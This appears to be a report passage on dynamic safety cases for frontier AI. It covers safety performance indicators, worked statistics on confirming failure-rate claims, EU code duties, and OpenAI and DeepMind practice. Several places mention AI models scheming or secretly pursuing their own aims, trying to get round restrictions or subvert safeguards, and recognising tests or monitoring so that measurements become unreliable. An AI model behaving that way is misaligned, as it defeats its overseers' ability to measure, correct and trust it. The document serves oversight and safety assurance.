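Williams and colleagues compared OpenAI's forecasts with real conversations to test a forecasting method. Some safety engineers want to write such comparisons into the safety case, so that a bad result casts doubt on a particular claim and requires a named person to respond.

### From static to dynamic safety cases

Engineers traditionally write a safety case to get a design approved, and they expect to change it rarely. In 2015, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed an alternative in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, with an example from aviation. With a dynamic safety case, the operator keeps testing the design-stage assumptions while the system runs, and tries to correct false ones before they cause an accident.

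Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, describe the traditional view that a safety argument was invalid to begin with if it needs changing after operation. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) takes a more lenient view of automated vehicles, treating a breached limit as a possible sign that the argument needs an update to prevent an unreasonable risk. This is practical, but if developers can respond to every breach by updating the argument, no breach will count as evidence that the original was wrong. The revised baselines at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant raised the same worry.

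The safety organisation UL published the first edition of UL 4600, its *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2020. The standard requires a safety case built from claims and uses driverless cars as its main example. It also requires safety performance indicators (SPIs), each of which ties a threshold to one claim. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), SPIs are meant to detect safety measures that may not work in operation as the designers planned.

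Suppose a company claims that its cars leave pedestrians enough room, and sets a limit on how often per million miles a car may pass within a metre of one. If the cars exceed the limit, the evidence no longer supports the claim. A count of close passes would not be a safety performance indicator (SPI) without a limit, and neither would a measure of passenger comfort, because no safety claim depends on it.

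Cârlan and colleagues applied these ideas to the most capable AI models in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They proposed a system that keeps the argument in a form software can check and links its claims to SPIs, so developers can revise the argument when the evidence changes. They demonstrated it on a safety case about a model's ability to help with cyberattacks. The revision is only partly automatic, and they stress that the first version of the argument still has to be correct.

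Later work has mostly added procedural detail. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) includes a phase for maintaining assurance once a system is in use, and calls for a new assessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds a comparison of each version with the one before, and requires evidence to be dated and linked to earlier versions. An auditor would need those dates to work out which forecast came before which result.

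Developers of narrower systems already build in some later checks. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of published studies, covers SMIRK, an automotive system whose safety case is paired with a monitor that detects inputs unlike the training data. Such a monitor tests an assumption behind the safety case, so it can warn of a problem before anyone is hurt.

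A developer also has to decide how much each new piece of evidence should change its confidence. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) uses a form of probability that splits an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the standard version, one good and one bad observation give a belief of 0.25, a disbelief of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With 50 of each, belief and disbelief are both about 0.49 and uncertainty is only 0.02. A single percentage would be 50% in both cases, so the developer couldn't tell from it whether to collect more data, as in the first case, or improve the system, as in the second.

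### From a claim to a response

A check needs a claim, a metric, a threshold, an owner and a required response. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Part of the check | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version A causes at most one serious failure per million conversations |
| Metric | Serious failures that reviewers find in a random sample of 100,000 conversations a day |
| Threshold | Three failures found within ten days |
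| Owner | A named safety manager outside the product team |
| Required response | Restrict the feature involved within a day, look for the cause, and withdraw the claim until new evidence supports it |

The developer has to define "serious failure" before release, with examples of borderline cases. Otherwise reviewers could decide after the third failure that one of them was not serious. The sample of conversations also has to be random. Sampling only conversations that users complain about would exaggerate the failure rate, and sampling only those from cautious business customers would probably understate it.

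The threshold of three detected failures balances false alarms against missed problems. Reviewers read a million conversations in each ten-day period, and these contain one serious failure on average if the claim is exactly true. If reviewers catch half of all failures, they will find an average of 0.5 per period and have a 1.4 per cent chance of finding three or more. If the true rate is ten times the claimed one, they will find an average of five and have an 88 per cent chance of reaching the threshold. Over six successive periods, a model that only just meets the claim has about an 8 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm.

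The owner needs the authority to carry out the response without first having to convince others that the alarm is real. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for some of its training and testing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's software is meant to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If the alert points to a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. This rule sets a clear response to an event, and it would become part of a dynamic safety case if OpenAI also stated which claim such an alert puts in doubt.

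### How long it takes to confirm the claim

Confirming the hypothetical claim takes longer than detecting a large breach of it. If n conversations contain no serious failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so a developer needs about 3 million such conversations to put the limit at one per million. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, they have to read about 6 million conversations and find no serious failures. At 100,000 conversations a day, that takes about 60 days.

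A model that only just meets the claim has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result in this test. A model with one serious failure per 10 million conversations has a 74 per cent chance. The developer therefore needs a model about ten times better than the claim to have a good chance of confirming it in 60 days. If the reviewers find one failure, the test will need about 9.5 million conversations in total, or 95 days.

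The developer also has to know the catch rate, which it can estimate by planting known failures in the sample and counting how many the reviewers notice. If they notice 50 out of 100, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the developer needs 7.5 million conversations and 75 days. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, so even 75 days could be too short.

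A model version may not stay in service much longer than a later check takes. OpenAI released the four versions of GPT-5 that Williams and colleagues studied within about seven months, roughly ten weeks apart. A 60-day check that began on release day would end shortly before the next version appeared, and a 95-day check would end afterwards. The result might still help customers who keep using the old version, but it would come too late for many of the conversations it concerned.

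Reviewing a million conversations a day would cut the wait for the 6 million to six days. The developer can pay for faster review, whereas the operator of a repository has to wait the full thirty years. This advantage shrinks for much rarer failures. Checking a claimed failure rate of one in 100 million would require reviewing 600 million conversations, which would take 600 days even at the faster rate.

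The calculation assumes that the model, its users and the catch rate stay the same. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* accepts that such assumptions are normally wrong but defends calculating with them. A claim that lacks support even when all the evidence is treated as relevant will have less support when some of that evidence is out of date.

Developers could try to carry evidence over from one version to the next by running both on the same prompts. This works for common failures. But if neither version fails in 100,000 prompts, the upper limit on the new version's failure rate is still 30 per million, thirty times the claimed rate. The rest of the confidence has to come from an argument that the new version is similar to the old one, and Littlewood and Strigini found that engineers have no accepted measure of that similarity.

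A rate per conversation is also a poor measure of total harm. If people hold 10 million conversations a day with the model, the claim allows ten serious failures a day, or 600 during a 60-day check. If use doubles, the number of failures doubles and the claim still holds. A safety case for a service that can grow this fast should probably limit the total number of failures as well.

### What carries over from repositories

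AI developers have far more data than repository operators. A pressure sensor in clay might supply 25 useful yearly readings, while a popular chatbot can produce millions of conversations in a day. AI developers can also test a safety claim during the period it covers, so they don't have to extrapolate from 25 years of data to 100,000 years. A good record therefore supports the claim much more directly.

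A developer that keeps an old version of an AI model can also test it on new prompts years later. If the old version also fails more often on the new prompts, people are probably using the product differently, but if only the new version does, the model is the more likely cause. The Arizona groundwater audit had to make a similar distinction, between a poor model and a wrong assumption about pumping, without being able to run the aquifer again.

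AI developers can also get feedback fast enough for it to be useful. They can find a fault within days, correct it for every user and check the correction the same week, whereas engineers at the Prototype Repository had to wait years to learn that the backfill was too loose.

These advantages mostly concern frequent failures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to losses above $1 billion, in a single incident. A developer can't responsibly wait for such incidents to confirm that they are rare. Safety cases for repositories have the same difficulty with doses in the distant future, and both kinds of safety case have to rely on smaller predictions that can be checked. For example, a developer could forecast how often a model will try to get round its restrictions, and how often the monitoring will catch it.

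Frequent changes to AI systems weaken the comparison with repositories. The copper around a canister will still be copper in fifty years, but a developer may retrain a model, give it new tools or change its instructions several times in one year. Some of these changes undermine the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, examines Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. One of these abilities is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. The reviewers point out that this ability also makes a product more useful, so the developer will try to increase it. They recommend that the safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

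DeepMind sets its alert thresholds with a margin, so that if a model stays below them, DeepMind can assume that models developed before the next regular test will not reach the critical level either. That assumption is a forecast, and the next round of tests can show whether it was right.

The way people use a model changes even when the model stays the same. People may begin to ask a chatbot about their medicines after it gains a reputation for good advice, or a company may connect it to a payment system. Future drilling near a repository is partly similar, because it depends more on the oil market than on the salt. But drilling rates in New Mexico took decades to triple, while use of a new AI feature could triple in weeks.

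Some users will deliberately try to make the model fail. Suppose someone finds wording that always causes a serious failure, and it spreads until one conversation in 10,000 contains it. The failure rate would rise to 100 per million, a hundred times the claimed rate, without any change to the model. Sixty clean days before the discovery would have given almost no protection. Groundwater also gets through weak points, but users can share the weaknesses they find and change their approach when developers fix one.

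Every copy of a model has the same faults. A bad weld may affect only one of 3,300 canisters, but a phrase that defeats one copy of a model will probably defeat them all. Statistically, a million conversations with one model are closer to repeated tests of a single machine than to tests of a million machines. They can measure the model's failure rate under present conditions, but not its failure rate if conditions change for all the copies at once. One correction can also fix the same fault in every copy.

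A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. This affects checks on real conversations less than laboratory tests, and the simulated conversations in OpenAI's study were about as hard to identify as tests as real conversations were. But a model that can recognise tests might also learn to recognise monitoring, and the developer's measurements could then become less reliable as the model became more capable. A repository has no real parallel to this, because clay cannot detect that it is being monitored, although a sensor's cable may disturb it.

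### What developers and regulators require

The main update duties come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code is voluntary, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission accepts it as adequate for showing compliance with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they must go through this process before releasing a covered model and before a significant update.

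Under its framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new uses or a serious incident, has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risk. For its most capable models, it also decides every six months whether an update is due. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month away, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code.

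The exception for an imminent successor saves work on a report that will soon matter less. It also applies when the old model has its longest operating record, so OpenAI could replace the model without comparing that record with the original report. The framework does require OpenAI to document foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. OpenAI could turn these conditions into SPIs by attaching a measurement and a limit to each.

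The code sets deadlines for reporting incidents. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives developers two days to report a serious disruption to critical infrastructure after learning of it, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights. OpenAI introduced a voluntary scheme in September 2026, under which it may publish an incident before it has finished investigating. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company released details of six previously unreported cases at the same time. One dated from October 2025, eleven months earlier. As with driverless cars, an auditor could not calculate a failure rate from such reports alone.

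OpenAI has begun to apply safety cases to training as well. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. It described full safety cases as an aspiration. By 18 November, it had reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before advancing from research to internal use and then to public release.

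The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the September guidelines include storing records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them, and tracking how often models recognise tests, with limits that block further work. The guidelines do not cover internal or public use. The protected records would help anyone who later checks a forecast against what happened. OpenAI could store the forecasts in the same place at almost no extra cost.

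Outside checks are also increasing. METR has reviewed Anthropic's published risk reports. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to place assessors inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators employee-level access.

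Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims. One is that OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use. This claim is about the operating record, and a single attempt would refute it. If Apollo finds no attempt, that result will be only as reliable as the detection methods, which Apollo will assess under another of the four claims.

| Requirement or practice | What has to be kept | Does anyone have to score old predictions? |
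|---|---|---|
| Model reports under the EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Justifications for accepting risk; the code also protects model documentation | OpenAI's framework contains no such duty |
| Incident reports under the EU code | Facts about serious incidents | The reporting deadlines do not call for it |
| OpenAI's guidelines for training | Unalterable records of agents' activity | The published summary mentions none |
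| Anthropic's risk reports | The published reports | METR's review does not in itself create a duty |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Apollo's two public reports | Apollo will test one claim about past behaviour, but has announced no scoring of forecasts |

Of the duties in the table, the code's duty to protect documents comes closest to requiring an archive. Freshfields' *The final general purpose AI code of practice* explains that developers must retain the documented information as evidence of compliance and guard it against unintended changes. This preserves predictions only if the developer wrote them down. A developer could meet every duty in the table while replacing each old risk estimate with a better one, without anyone learning how accurate the old estimates were.

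### Objections to later checks

Monitoring is expensive. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI estimates that its expanded system adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Large developers can afford this more easily than small ones, so requiring it of every developer could leave the market to a few companies. Developers might also prevent more harm by spending the money on finding faults before release.

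Careful review also takes time. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months on the DeepMind safety case, roughly four person-months in all. Those three months are longer than the ten weeks between versions of GPT-5. The effort was still tiny by the standards of other industries. Finland's regulator and its experts spent more than 250 person-years on Onkalo, about 750 times as much.

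Confidentiality limits what outsiders can check. Users have not agreed to let strangers read their conversations, and a published list of failures could teach people how to cause them. Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects its conclusions. This is a reasonable compromise, though readers will sometimes have to accept a result without seeing the evidence for it.

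Confidentiality is less of an obstacle to keeping forecasts, because a developer can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file that holds the forecast. An auditor who is later shown the file can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the numbers. The developer could still prepare several forecasts and show only the best one, so it would have to register them all.

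Many present claims are too vague to score. The DeepMind safety case did not define "severe harm", so Barrett and his colleagues adopted a definition that begins at 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses above $1 billion from one incident. OpenAI's threshold is more than 50 deaths. An incident with 60 deaths could therefore refute a claim under OpenAI's threshold but not under Barrett's definition. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Nor could they tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything.

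The same review shows that some premises can be tested without waiting. DeepMind's argument relied on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Their other example, a bad software release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, is weaker because the loss is below their own limit for severe harm. One sound counterexample is enough to refute the premise as worded, but an accidental failure is weaker evidence about deliberate sabotage.

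A more basic objection is that safety cases may encourage developers to defend a conclusion. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects safety cases to have bad effects on how people reason, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues call bureaucratic safety cases "paper safety", but they think the answer is to use safety cases properly, from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They criticise developers for arguing mainly that a finished model passed its tests. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions made throughout their design, not just because the test aircraft stayed in the air.

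The record of safety cases in older industries does not settle this dispute. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) note in *Safety Cases* that supporters have justified safety cases with theory and various plausible, common-sense arguments. A developer who adopts safety cases because nuclear operators use them relies on much the same kind of argument.

A clean record can also give people too much confidence. In the invented example, suppose that reviewers catch 5 per cent of serious failures but the developer believes they catch half. The model causes five serious failures per million conversations, five times the claimed rate. Over 60 days and 6 million reviewed conversations, the reviewers would find 1.5 failures on average, with a 22 per cent chance of finding none. If they found none, the developer would announce with 95 per cent confidence that the model met its claim. At 10 million conversations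 a day, users would have experienced about 3,000 serious failures over those 60 days.
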